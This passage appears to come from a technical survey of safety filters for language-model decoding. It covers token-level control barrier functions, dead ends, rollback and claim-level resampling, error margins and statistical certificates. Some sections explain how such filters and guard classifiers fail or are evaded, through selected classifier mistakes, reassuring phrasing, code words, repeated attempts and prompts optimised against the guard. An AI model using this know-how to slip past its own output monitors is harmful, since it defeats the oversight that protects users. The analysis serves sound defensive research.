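The token filter needs at least one token that passes. A true control barrier function guarantees one at every safe prefix. Training a safety classifier doesn't enforce this, so the classifier may approve a prefix and then reject every possible next token.

### A safe prefix with no way forward

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the prefix "I love how you never" a score of 0.30, mainly because of the word "love", and the language model considers only five next words.

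| Next word | Base probability | Score after it | Likely continuation | Score after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| listen | 0.35 | −0.50 | "listen to" | −0.55 |
| help | 0.25 | −0.45 | "help out" | −0.50 |
| give | 0.20 | −0.05 | "give up" | 0.80 |
| learn | 0.15 | −0.40 | "learn anything" | −0.60 |
| complain | 0.05 | −0.10 | "complain." | 0.55 |

For any γ, the next score must be at least zero. All five words score below zero, so none is allowed, even though two of them would begin a compliment. The score has the right sign for the prefix and both compliments, but it is not a control barrier function because no next word meets the condition.

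Raising γ creates more dead ends. At γ = 1, every prefix that scores higher than all of its one-token extensions is a dead end.

Miyaoka and Inoue's definition of a control barrier function for continuous-time systems requires that a suitable input exist. Their definition for text, which they call a "language-constraint function", requires only that the score have the right sign. Their statement that the filter always keeps the text in the safe set therefore holds only while the filter finds tokens to keep. If no token is allowed, the search loop in their pseudocode has no exit and would run past the end of the vocabulary.

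The strictest setting, γ = 1, came closest to leaving no allowed token, with about 10,500 rejections per text of up to 30 tokens. Even so, the filter rarely, if ever, searched the whole vocabulary. If Miyaoka and Inoue continued each of their 50 openings once, the filter rejected about 525,000 tokens in total. Llama 3 has more than 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the filter can have rejected all of them in at most five of the roughly 1,500 steps.

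With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the classifier nearly always accepts at least one, but it may do so by mistake. Suppose that every possible next token would spoil the text and that the classifier wrongly accepts one token in a thousand. It then accepts about 100 tokens, so a filter with K = 30 finds its 30 candidates and continues decoding. The allowed mass M is a better warning sign than the number of allowed tokens. If M is one in a million, the KL divergence for that step is 13.8 nats, and an operator could reasonably treat the prefix as a dead end.

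Some continuous-time models avoid the problem. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* treats the tokens as the state of a continuous-time system. It proves that, if a controller acts on the first token alone, any function satisfying mild assumptions is a control barrier function. An ordinary decoder has less freedom because it can only append one token from a fixed list.

### Why the exact value function never gets stuck

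With the exact value function, at least one token is always allowed. V(x) is the weighted average of V(x ⊕ t) over the next tokens, and an average cannot exceed its largest term, so at least one token t has V(x ⊕ t) ≥ V(x).

Let h(x) = V(x) − c, and suppose h(x) ≥ 0. For that token

h(x ⊕ t) ≥ h(x) ≥ γ·h(x),

where the last step uses γ ≤ 1. The barrier condition can therefore be met at every safe prefix for every γ, including γ = 1.

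Einbinder and colleagues assume that some token passes at every prefix their filter can reach, and call this mild when c is not too large. With the exact V, the assumption is unnecessary if the prompt's value is at least c. If the prompt's value is below c, they need the assumption only for the first token, because any token that passes raises the value to at least c.

The averaging property also shows how much probability survives. Let f = c + γ·(V(x) − c) be the lowest next value that the filter allows. Allowed tokens have a value of at most 1, and disallowed tokens have values below f, so

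V(x) ≤ M + (1 − M)·f, and therefore M ≥ (V(x) − f)/(1 − f).

The table gives this lower bound on M for c = 0.5.

| Current V | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 |

A mild filter always leaves most of the distribution intact when the state is well inside the safe set. An allowed token still exists near the threshold, or when γ is close to 1, but it may be very improbable.

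A finished text is either safe or unsafe, so its V is 1 or 0. If the filter runs through the last token with any c above zero, a finished text with V = 0 cannot pass. Every output is therefore safe, provided that the prompt starts with V ≥ c. Einbinder and colleagues state the weaker corollary that the chance of a safe ending stays at or above c, but that bound implies certainty when applied to the finished text.

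This holds for c = 0.005 as well as for c = 0.5. The threshold determines when the filter intervenes. In the earlier example with "Sure" and "Sorry", a filter with c = 0.5 rules out "Sure" immediately, while one with c = 0.005 allows it and has to intervene later.

### Where the argument fails in practice

Einbinder and colleagues' results fall short of this ideal. With 40 candidates per step on HH-RLHF, 83% of responses were harmless at their mildest setting and 96% at the two strictest. With the exact V and prompts above the threshold, 100% would be harmless at every setting. Disagreement between judges can't explain the gap, because the same language model labelled the training data and graded the responses.

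The main problem is that the filter uses an estimate of V, which need not have the averaging property. The network predicts the outcome separately for each prefix, so it can output 0.55 for a prefix and 0.45 for every extension of it. With c = 0.5, the filter would allow that prefix but none of its extensions. The estimate also need not be 0 or 1 for a finished text. On BeaverTails, the network detected only 59% of unsafe responses from its outputs in the last quarter of the text. A more accurate classifier could check the finished text, but if it rejected every available ending, the decoder would have no allowed choice for the last token.

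A limited candidate list can cause failure even with the exact V. If a decoder draws K tokens from the base distribution, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − M)^K. For M = 0.02, that chance is 82% with 10 draws, 45% with 40 and 20% with 80.

Finally, a prompt may start below the threshold. If V = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the averaging property guarantees a token with a value of at least 0.3, but not one that reaches 0.5. With the exact V, the operator could lower c to 0.3 for this prompt and still get only safe outputs. When a network estimates V, lowering c lets through more of the texts that the network scores incorrectly.

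### Stopping, or taking the best rejected token

A decoder with no other safe token can end the text, much as a car with no safe way forward can often brake. If the score depends only on the words so far, the end-of-text token leaves it unchanged, so at a safe prefix this token satisfies the barrier condition for every γ. Formally, any such score is therefore a control barrier function as long as the decoder may stop anywhere. But stopping at "I love how you never" doesn't give a useful answer, and CBF-LLM's loop would still try to add 29 more tokens.

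Switching to a prepared refusal would read better, but the refusal has to pass the filter too. The sentiment score counts neutral text as unsafe, so the filter would probably reject "I can't help with that."

When all K candidates fail, Einbinder and colleagues' decoder continues with the one that has the highest estimated V. They measured how often all candidates failed for K = 10, 20, 40 and 80. As before, a higher α lets the filter alter more of the safe responses. Each range in the table covers the four values of K.

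| α | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5–2.0% | 1.0–3.5% | 0–0.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.5–2.0% | 4.0–8.0% | 3.0–3.5% |
| 0.45 | 2.5–5.0% | 4.5–5.0% | 3.5–5.5% |
| 0.65 | 6.5–9.5% | 4.5–6.5% | 2.5–5.5% |
| 0.85 | 68.0–71.5% | 6.5–9.5% | 5.0–9.5% |

The 70% figure is presumably the share of responses in which the fallback occurred at least once, not the share of steps, because the standard errors match those of a yes-or-no count over 200 responses.

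Drawing more candidates hardly helped. At α = 0.85 on HH-RLHF, the rate at which no candidate was allowed was 70.0% with 10 candidates and 71.5% with 80. The rate would have fallen if the decoder had only missed allowed tokens by chance. The total probability of allowed tokens at these steps was therefore probably close to zero, which suggests dead ends in the estimated score.

The fallback did not visibly reduce safety. At α = 0.85 on HH-RLHF, between 93.5% and 96% of responses were harmless, about the same as at α = 0.65, where the fallback was much rarer. This may be because the best rejected token is often only slightly below a very high threshold. The fallback did slow decoding, from 57 to 45 tokens per second with 40 candidates.

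The fallback breaks the induction behind forward invariance, since the prefix is now outside the safe set. The rule V ≥ c then requires a full return at the next token, which may trigger the fallback again, whereas a condition with γ above zero would allow a gradual return. In the example, the highest-scoring rejected word is "give" at −0.05, and "up" then raises the score to 0.80. The fallback succeeds here only because "give" happened to begin a compliment.

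### Scoring several tokens at once

The multi-step version of CBF-LLM, which scores the text only at the end of each block of H tokens, could find "give up" directly. It samples blocks from the unfiltered model until K have passed, then picks one of the K at random, weighted by their probabilities.

With H = 2, about a quarter of the blocks in the example would pass if "up" and the full stop always followed "give" and "complain", so the program would need about eight draws to collect two that pass. Here too, the loop never ends if no block can pass.

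In their full comparison with blockwise best-of-K, Miyaoka and Inoue used H = 3, the 50 difficult openings from the single-token experiment, and γ = 0.2 for the filter.

| | Filter, K = 2 | Best-of-K, K = 2 | Filter, K = 4 | Best-of-K, K = 4 | Filter, K = 5 | Best-of-K, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-positive texts | 0% | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Naturalness | 0.722 | 0.592 | 0.718 | 0.695 | 0.727 | 0.701 |
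| Seconds per token | 0.157 | 0.309 | 0.333 | 0.655 | 0.419 | 1.05 |

The 30-point difference at K = 2 overstates the filter's advantage, because the filter counts only accepted blocks towards K. If half of all blocks pass, a filter with K = 2 draws four on average, and best-of-K with four draws left only 2% of texts non-positive. Still, the filter never accepts a failing block, while best-of-K must accept one when all K fail.

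The filter took about half as long as best-of-K, even though best-of-K draws exactly K blocks and the filter draws at least K. The two implementations must differ in some other way, so the times are of little use for comparing the methods.

The final choice counts each block's probability a second time, and the resulting bias grows with K. Suppose two acceptable blocks have base probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The likelier block already makes up two-thirds of accepted draws, which is the correct share. Choosing among those draws by probability raises its share to 74% for K = 2 and towards 80% as K grows. For large K, the method samples each block in proportion to the square of its probability, as if at a lower temperature. Choosing uniformly among the accepted draws would correct this.

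This preference for common phrases probably doesn't explain the large gap in naturalness at K = 2, because the preference should become stronger as K increases, but the filter's grades barely changed between K = 2 and K = 5.

Longer blocks provide more lookahead. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that, among responses that were safe so far, higher risk scores from its probe were associated with more unsafe continuations. It then sampled 24 blocks of 64 tokens from each safe prefix, 384 in all, to test whether the probe could identify risky branches early enough to cut them off. A 64-token block usually extends past an ambiguous phrase, but rejecting it wastes far more computation than rejecting a block of three.

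### Going back to an earlier prefix

If the problem began earlier in the text, searching from the current prefix won't help much. The decoder can instead delete some tokens and try again, as long as the user hasn't seen them.

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) holds back the most recent 40 tokens in a buffer. A guard model checks the whole response every 20 tokens. If it detects unsafe content, the program deletes the buffer, restores the language model's internal state from 40 tokens earlier and generates a new buffer. The program repeats this until the guard model detects no unsafe content or it reaches a set number of attempts (five in the main experiment).

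The model can fill the new buffer by ordinary sampling or by a changed procedure. In introspection, the researchers' own procedure, the model reads its unsafe draft and writes a short self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This text fills the new buffer and steers what follows. The researchers also tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts the logits of a deliberately unsafe model from those of the main model.

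The experiments used the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and prompts from BeaverTails. GPT-4o compared the method's answers with its own, and quality is the share of these comparisons that the method won.

| Method | Harmful responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.28% | – |
| Rollback, ordinary sampling | 10.06% | 58.3% |
| Rollback, opening phrase only | 6.09% | 55.2% |
| Rollback, self-criticism without the set phrase | 5.79% | 54.7% |
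| Rollback, full introspection | 4.53% | 56.0% |
| Contrastive decoding at every token | 6.55% | near 0 |
| Rollback, contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.6% |

Rollback with ordinary sampling removed less than a fifth of the harmful responses, possibly because the decoder returned to points where a safe ending was already unlikely. If the unmodified model continues from the rollback point, the chance of a safe ending is the value function V at that point. Suppose V is 0.5 before the word "Sure" and 0.01 after it. If the decoder returns to just after "Sure", 28 attempts have only a 25% chance of producing at least one safe ending. If it returns to just before "Sure", five attempts have a 97% chance.

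A 40-token buffer is usually long enough to remove the unsafe passage itself, if the guard reacts as quickly as the streaming classifiers described earlier, but it may not remove the harmless opening that led there. Hu and colleagues found that lengthening the buffer reduced harmful responses more than allowing extra attempts. With introspection and a 20-token buffer, the rate of harmful responses levelled off at around 4.5%, even with up to 28 attempts. With a single attempt and buffers of up to 60 tokens, it fell to about 1%. This is consistent with the decoder needing to go back further, but a longer buffer also makes room for a longer self-criticism, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

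They also tested a version that rolls back once and then keeps the intervention on for the rest of the response, without further checks. With contrastive decoding at full strength, harmful responses fell from 4.57% to 3.54%, so repeated checks are not always safer than a single lasting change. Quality also fell, from 49.6% to 45.4%.

A fixed distance is a crude way to choose the rollback point. *RBCBF*, a method presented at ICML 2026, treats a violation as the result of risk that builds up along the prefix, and returns to a point that contributed decisively to it. It then changes the next-token distribution to satisfy several rules at once. Without this change, the model may take the same path again. In tests with jailbreak prompts, which are written to bypass a model's safety training, RBCBF produced fewer harmful responses than earlier rollback methods, and violations recurred less often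 after a rollback.

Errors in code and data formats, such as a missing bracket, are easier to locate because they are local, whereas a harmful answer may follow from a decision to comply made in the first few words. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) describes a code generator that checks each statement once it is complete and, if there is an error, goes back to its reported location. If that location is invalid or fails more than twice in a row, the generator goes back to the statement containing the token the model was least certain about. *ATLAS-RTC* (2026) describes a system that keeps a model's output in a required format, and reports that most successful recoveries needed only one rollback.

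### Checking whole claims

A decoder can delete a unit of meaning instead of a fixed number of tokens. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) divides the response into claims, which are usually about a sentence long.

1. The model writes until a full stop, line break or similar token becomes sufficiently likely and the claim has reached a minimum length.
2. A guard model reads the response so far. The program subtracts the probability of the likeliest unsafe category from the probability of "safe".
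3. If the difference is at or below a threshold, the program deletes the latest claim and lets the model write another.
4. When the number of deleted tokens passes a limit, the program disturbs the model's stored activations, for example with random noise, to get more varied continuations.

Step 4 provides a way out of a dead end, but it doesn't guarantee that the next claim will pass. In the pseudocode, the count of deleted tokens never goes down, so once the disturbance starts, it lasts until the end of the response. At a threshold of 1, which the paper describes as strict enforcement, the printed formula would reject every claim because the difference in step 2 can never exceed 1.

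Kang and colleagues assume that if the guard rejects a partial response at the end of any claim, it would also reject every complete response that begins with that text. This assumption fits irreversible harm, such as a leaked password, but not text that later words can make acceptable.

They derive a theorem from this assumption: if at least one acceptable response exists, the decoder without step 4 samples exactly from the model's distribution restricted to acceptable responses. The theorem is wrong as stated, because resampling claims distorts the distribution just as the token filter did in the example with "Well" and "But". Suppose the model begins with claim A or claim B equally often, both pass, and the guard accepts 90% of second claims after A and 10% after B. Half of the decoder's responses then begin with A, whereas 90% would under the restricted distribution.

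The error is in the sum over repeated attempts. Let u be the chance that the guard rejects a claim and v the chance that the model writes one particular acceptable claim. The chance that the decoder eventually accepts this claim is

v + u·v + u²·v + … = v/(1 − u).

The proof multiplies every term by an extra factor of 1 − u and arrives at v. This drops the rescaling at each claim. The theorem does hold if the product of the acceptance rates is the same along every acceptable response.

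The decoder can also get stuck when acceptable responses exist. If B passes but nothing after it does, the half of runs that choose B loop forever, although A leads to acceptable text. Under the assumption, a bad claim ruins the response, but a good claim may still leave no acceptable way to finish it. Returning to the beginning after every rejection, as in rejection sampling, would solve both problems, but it takes an average of 1/V(prompt) attempts, where V(prompt) is the probability that the guard accepts the complete response. If V(prompt) = 0.01, that is an average of 100 attempts. Deleting only the latest claim avoids most of this work.

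Kang and colleagues tested their decoder on harmful requests from two public benchmarks, with machine-optimised attack strings added. It had a lower average risk than a safety prompt, contrastive decoding or choosing the safest of ten complete responses. It took about 7 seconds per response, or under 5 when it reused the guard model's stored computations, compared with more than 40 for choosing the safest of ten. The risk was the guard model's estimate of the probability that the response was unsafe, so it could not account for harmful claims that the guard missed.

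## What can be guaranteed when the score is only an estimate

A classifier's output, written ĥ(x) here, only estimates the score h(x) that a filter needs, such as V(x) − c. Concluding that a text is harmless because every token met the barrier condition takes four inferences:

1. Every token met the barrier condition for ĥ, so ĥ was never negative.
2. ĥ was never negative, so h was never negative.
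3. h was never negative, so the finished text is safe according to the judge that labelled the training data.
4. The judge calls the text safe, so it does no harm.

The induction proves only that ĥ stays nonnegative. It would also hold for a function that gave every prefix a fixed random number, as long as the prompt's number was nonnegative and some token always passed. If h is the exact value function, no finished text that the judge considers unsafe can pass, so the guarantee extends to the judge's verdict. This has not been proved for Miyaoka and Inoue's sentiment score, since nobody has defined the correct score for a fragment such as "It is a".

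No theorem links the judge's verdicts to actual harm, and Einbinder and colleagues sometimes disagreed with their own judge. The inference from ĥ to h depends on how large the classifier's errors are and where they occur.

### An error margin

Suppose that ĥ is never off by more than η. Then any prefix with ĥ(x) ≥ η has h(x) ≥ 0. To stay among such prefixes, the filter can subtract η from the score before it applies the barrier condition:

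ĥ(x ⊕ t) − η ≥ γ·(ĥ(x) − η).

If the prompt has ĥ ≥ η, the usual induction shows that ĥ stays at or above η, so h never becomes negative. Without the margin, the filter ensures only that h ≥ −η.

The margin makes the filter stricter. In the five-token example, with a current score of 0.5 and γ = 0.5, a margin of 0.15 raises the floor from 0.25 to 0.325. The higher floor removes token 2 and cuts the allowed probability mass from 0.50 to 0.25.

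Robots face a worse version of this problem because their errors accumulate. Each disturbance moves the robot, and the next one acts on it from its new position. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, consider a system that meets the barrier condition on average and whose score never lands more than δ below its expected value. They show that if the system starts in the safe set, its score stays at or above −δ/(1 − γ), which is −0.5 for δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. A text classifier rereads the whole prefix at every step, so overrating one prefix by 0.1 does not make it overrate the next by 0.2.

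Nobody knows η for a real classifier. If an estimate of V were never off by as much as 0.5, it would classify every finished text correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but Einbinder and colleagues' probe misses many unsafe responses even near the end. The probe's calibration errors can't serve as η either, because they are averages over many prefixes.

An engineer can instead choose a margin that is large enough most of the time. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to calculate a range for the next one. In the simplest form of the method, the engineer sorts N past errors by size and uses the one at rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. With 999 errors and α = 0.05, this is the 950th smallest. The next error has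 at most a 5% chance of exceeding it if the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely.

Zhou and colleagues predict how far the next score will be above its floor, with a range around that prediction. They let the controller choose only inputs for which the lower end of the range is at least zero. The range can be wider in some states than in others, and can extend further below the prediction than above it.

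They point out that exchangeability can fail here because the controller's earlier choices affect the later data, so they adjust α after every step. With a target of 5% and a learning rate of 0.1, an outcome outside the range lowers α by 0.095, which widens the next range, and an outcome inside it raises α by 0.005. This works for a robot that can measure where it ended up. A decoder has no such measurement of whether the prefix it just extended was actually safe, so it can use a margin chosen in advance but can't correct that margin during decoding.

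### Small error rates over long texts

Even a margin that covers 99.9% of steps leaves a considerable risk over a whole response. If each step has a 0.1% chance of admitting a bad token, meaning one that makes the true score negative, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 500 steps is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39.

Even without independence, 39% is an upper limit if the chance is at most 0.1% at every step, whatever the decoder has written before. If 0.1% is only an average for each position in the text, the limit is the sum over the steps, 50%.

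The true figure could be much lower. Neighbouring prefixes differ by a single token, so a classifier that misclassifies one will often misclassify the next, and the errors might be concentrated in a few texts. At the extreme, if the same 0.1% of texts failed at every step, only 0.1% of texts would contain a bad token. It is therefore hard to estimate how many responses contain an error from the per-token error rate without also measuring how errors cluster.

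To keep the risk of failure below 1% over 500 steps without assuming that failures cluster, the chance of failure per step has to be about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Verifying a rate that low takes hundreds of thousands of labelled steps, which have to come from text generated with the filter running.

### Filtering selects the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's error rate on ordinary text can differ greatly from its error rate on the tokens that a filter accepts. Suppose the filter passes 95% of good tokens and 5% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of bad tokens among those it passes depends on the share of bad tokens among the candidates.

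| Bad tokens in the base distribution | Allowed mass | Bad tokens after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.14 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.06 | 84% |

The filter helps in every row, but it helps least where the model is most likely to write something harmful. When nearly all candidates are bad, most of those that pass have been misclassified.

The longer the filter searches, the more likely it is to accept a candidate that the classifier has wrongly scored above the threshold. Suppose that every candidate has a true V of 0.35, the threshold is 0.5, and the classifier's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single candidate then has about a 7% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 40 different candidates passes is 94%.

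In Einbinder and colleagues' simulations with 50 tokens, the effect depended on the values near the threshold. They calculated the share of the filter's output that went to tokens whose true value was below the threshold. When most of the base probability was on values around 0.4 and the threshold was 0.55, this share was 27% with random errors of up to 0.1. It rose to 86% with errors of the same size that always pushed values toward the threshold. When the values formed two well-separated groups, the share was less than 5% with random errors of up to 0.2.

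In their experiments with real models, adding candidates did not visibly make responses more harmful. On HH-RLHF with α = 0.65, 94% of responses were harmless with 10 candidates and 96.5% with 80. Their decoder stops at the first token that passes, so extra candidates matter only after several rejections, and few of the prompts may have led to prefixes where almost every candidate was bad. With about 200 responses per setting, the experiment would also have missed an effect of one or two percentage points.

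One sample response suggests how an unsafe answer can get past the filter. Asked how to manipulate people, the unfiltered model wrote about the harm manipulation does. The filtered model introduced its answer as insights into preventing manipulation but then listed manipulators' tactics, and the judge labelled the answer unsafe. The reassuring phrase may have raised the estimate of V without making the rest of the answer safer.

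### When the barrier condition holds only on average

Soft reweighting can meet the barrier condition on average while still allowing individual tokens that break it. If the classifier sometimes makes errors, the true score could also meet the condition only on average. Control theory has a guarantee for conditions that hold on average, which Cosner and colleagues adapted in 2023 from earlier work by Kushner for use with discrete-time barrier functions.

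Assume that h never exceeds some maximum M, and that at every step the expected next score is at least γ·h(x), with γ above zero. Then the probability of leaving the safe set within T steps is at most

1 − γ^T·h(x(0))/M.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, which applies to any nonnegative quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. The probability that such a quantity ever rises above a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. For example, a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever holding more than ten dollars.

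The quantity to use here is

W(k) = M·γ^(−T) − γ^(−k)·h(x(k)), for k from 0 to T.

1. W is never negative, because h is at most M and γ^(−k) is at most γ^(−T).
2. Its expected next value is at most its current value, because the expected value of γ^(−(k+1))·h(x(k+1)) is at least γ^(−(k+1))·γ·h(x(k)) = γ^(−k)·h(x(k)).
3. If h(x(k)) is negative at some step, W(k) is above M·γ^(−T).
4. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most W(0)/(M·γ^(−T)) = 1 − γ^T·h(x(0))/M.

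The bound weakens quickly with length. The table assumes a start at 80% of the maximum score.

| γ | T = 100 | T = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For γ = 0.99, a guarantee that at most 71% of 100-token texts leave the safe set is of little use, but no better bound is possible from the same information. The worst case is a score that at each step either jumps to its maximum M or falls just below zero, with probabilities that make the average condition hold exactly. This score stays nonnegative at the first step with probability γ·h(x(0))/M and at each later step with probability γ, so it stays nonnegative for all T steps with probability γ^T·h(x(0))/M. Real systems usually behave better, and Cosner and colleagues found the bound quite conservative in their simulations.

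The 2024 paper improves on it by using more information. Cosner and colleagues assume a limit δ on how far the score can land below its expected value in one step, and a limit σ² on its variance. Freedman's inequality then gives the bound

(b/(a + b))^(a + b)·e^a, where a = γ^T·h(x(0))/δ and b = σ²·T/δ².

For γ = 0.99, T = 100 and h(x(0)) = 0.8, the bound is about 5% if σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If σ = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, it is 85%, which is worse than the 71% from the simpler bound with M = 1. The improvement over the simpler bound therefore depends on the score changing gradually, as a walking robot's distance from an obstacle does. In text, a single word like "clumsy" can turn a clearly positive score negative.

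*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) makes a related criticism of the conditions in this line of work, which use only the mean of the next score. These conditions can be stricter than necessary when more is known about the score's distribution, and they can't be used when the mean is unknown.

Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, object that safety on average is meaningful over many runs but guarantees little about any single run. They replace the average over all outcomes with the average over the worst ones, for example the worst 10%. In the five-token example, reweighting with λ = 0.84 raised the average next score to the required 0.25, but the worst 10% of outcomes averaged −0.11. Under the hard filter, the worst 10% averaged 0.30.

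A condition on the average over a share of the worst outcomes lies between reweighting and filtering. If the share includes all outcomes, this is the ordinary average condition, and as the share shrinks towards zero, it approaches the hard filter. Singletary and colleagues prove a result about such averages, applied step after step, but do not derive the probability that a run leaves the safe set.

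### How many safe texts the filter disturbs

Value-filtered decoding has a guarantee of a different kind, which limits unnecessary interventions. Let p be the chance that the base model answers a given prompt safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, among the base model's safe responses, the share in which V ever falls below c is at most

c/(1 − c)·E[(1 − p)/p],

where E is the average over the prompts that led to those responses. The filter would have changed these responses for no reason. If p = 0.9 for every prompt, the bound is 0.11 at c = 0.5 and 0.44 at c = 0.8.

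The proof again uses Ville's inequality, but counting responses also works. If p = 0.9, about 100 of 1,000 responses end unsafely. With c = 0.8, a response whose V falls below 0.8 has a more than 20% chance of ending unsafely from that point. At most 500 responses can fall that low, because otherwise more than 100 would end unsafely. At most 80% of those 500 end safely, so at most 400 of the 900 safe responses, or 44%, ever fall below 0.8.

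Prompts with a high p contribute more safe responses and so count for more in the average over prompts. With this weighting, E[(1 − p)/p] equals the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of safe ones, so an operator needs only the overall rate of safe responses. If 86% of responses are safe, the bound is 16% at c = 0.5, and lowering it to 5% requires a c of about 0.235.

All of this assumes the exact V. An estimate need not have the averaging property on which the proof relies, so Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold from held-out data instead:

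1. They collect prompts and base-model responses that the judge labelled safe and that played no part in training.
2. For each response they record the lowest estimate of V at any token. The filter would have intervened exactly when this minimum is below c.
3. They choose the highest c for which few enough minima fall below it.

With 860 safe responses and a target α of 5%, at most 42 of the minimum scores may fall below the threshold c, so c is set to the 43rd smallest. A new safe response is equally likely to take any of the 861 ranks, so its minimum score falls below c with probability at most 43/861, just under 5%. The measured rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to the target throughout the experiments.

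This guarantee holds for any estimator, however poor. A classifier that output random numbers would disturb at most 5% of safe responses while detecting almost no harmful ones. The calibration therefore does not limit how many harmful responses get through.

Applying the same method to held-out unsafe responses would not limit how often the filtered output is harmful. Until the filter rejects its first token, the text is exactly what the base model would have written, so the held-out responses are representative. They are enough for counting unnecessary interventions, because that count depends only on whether a first rejection occurs. After a rejection, the decoder writes something new, and base-model responses can't be used to estimate how often that new text is harmful.

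### C-SafeGen's certificate

A bound on harm has to be based on the output of the complete system. Kang and colleagues obtain one by running their decoder on calibration prompts and using the guard model to estimate the risk of each response, from 0 to 1. Two standard statistical inequalities turn the average of these risks into an upper bound that holds with a chosen confidence, and the certificate uses the lower result.

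If the average risk over 1,000 independent prompts is 2%, the bound at 95% confidence is just over 3%. If the average is zero, the bound is still about 3% after 100 prompts and about 0.3% after 1,000.

As printed, the theorem bounds the risk of a new response with high probability, but the proof bounds only the average risk. If half of all responses have a risk of 0 and half have a risk of 0.10, the bound approaches the average of 0.05 as the calibration set grows, but half of the responses exceed it.

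A companion theorem helps an operator choose among decoder settings by testing each one against a target risk. The more settings there are, the stronger the evidence each test requires. With 20 settings and a total error allowance of 5%, each test can have at most a 0.25% chance of wrongly certifying its setting. In experiments with a target of 0.10, the measured risk was below the target at every setting.

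All these results use the guard model both to define risk and to select which claims the decoder keeps, so a harmful claim that the guard consistently misclassifies as safe also counts as safe in the certificate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the underlying classifier. In their experiments, the bound exceeds the average risk on test prompts, but they measure that average with the same guard.

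The same statistics would work with human verdicts, recorded as 0 for harmless and 1 for harmful. If people checked 300 of the filtered system's responses and found none harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses would be 1% at 95% confidence. With 3,000 responses and none harmful, it would be 0.1%. This bound would account for the classifier's mistakes and the filter's tendency to select text that the classifier misjudges, because people would be judging what the system actually produced. Checking that many responses would be expensive, and the bound would still hold only on average and for prompts like those in the sample.

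### What adversarial prompts do to the assumptions

An attacker chooses prompts to make the system fail, so error rates measured on ordinary prompts no longer apply. The induction for ĥ still holds for any prompt that starts with a nonnegative score, as long as some token always passes. But if the attacker chooses a prompt that starts outside the safe set, the operator has to refuse it or give up the guarantee.

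An error margin works only if η covers the largest error on any text an attacker can bring about. Attackers look for texts where the error is large, for example by having the model use code words that the classifier doesn't recognise, so a margin that covers the error on 95% of ordinary prefixes may not cover it on any of the attackers' prefixes.

An attacker can weaken guarantees based on per-step error rates in two ways. One is to write a prompt that makes most continuations harmful, which moves the filter toward the bottom row of the earlier table, where most of the tokens it accepts are mistakes. The other is to keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The bounds for conditions that hold on average have a similar weakness, because they require the condition to hold at every prefix the system can reach,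 including those an attacker leads it to.

If V is exact, the bound on unnecessary interventions still holds under attack, but it becomes uninformative. At c = 0.5, it reaches 100% when half of the base model's responses are unsafe. This matters little, since an operator has no reason to preserve the original answers to an attacker's prompts. For other users, the recalibrated threshold remains valid as long as their prompts still resemble the calibration data.

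C-SafeGen's certificate covers attacks only if the calibration prompts include them. Kang and colleagues optimised the adversarial strings in their tests against the language model alone. If an attacker also optimised against the guard and the decoder, the prompts would be of a different kind and the certificate would not cover them. Kang and colleagues list new adversarial strategies among the changes that could make the certificate fail after deployment.

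## Choosing what to control: tokens, logits or activations

A language model computes activations and converts them into logits, then into probabilities, from which the decoder samples the next token. A safety filter can act at any of these stages. A filter that acts later needs less access to the model and controls the next token more exactly.

A filter can control one quantity and compute its score from another. Einbinder and colleagues estimate V from activations but use the estimate to accept or reject tokens. Scoring this way takes little extra computation, because the computation that produces an accepted token's activations can also supply the logits for the next token, and only the work done on rejected candidates is wasted.

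### Finite changes to logits

Removing a token is the same as setting its logit to minus infinity. Softmax then gives the token zero probability and rescales the others, as the token filter does. Every finite logit gives a probability above zero, so a method that makes finite changes can't ensure that the drawn token meets the barrier condition unless a later step removes tokens.

A large enough finite change to the logits nearly rules out failing tokens. If half of the base probability is on tokens that fail the condition, and the decoder subtracts d from the logit of each, the chance of drawing a failing token is 1/(1 + e^d). The last column assumes that this chance is the same at all 500 steps.

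| Subtracted from the logit | Failing token, per step | At least one in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 0.0001% |

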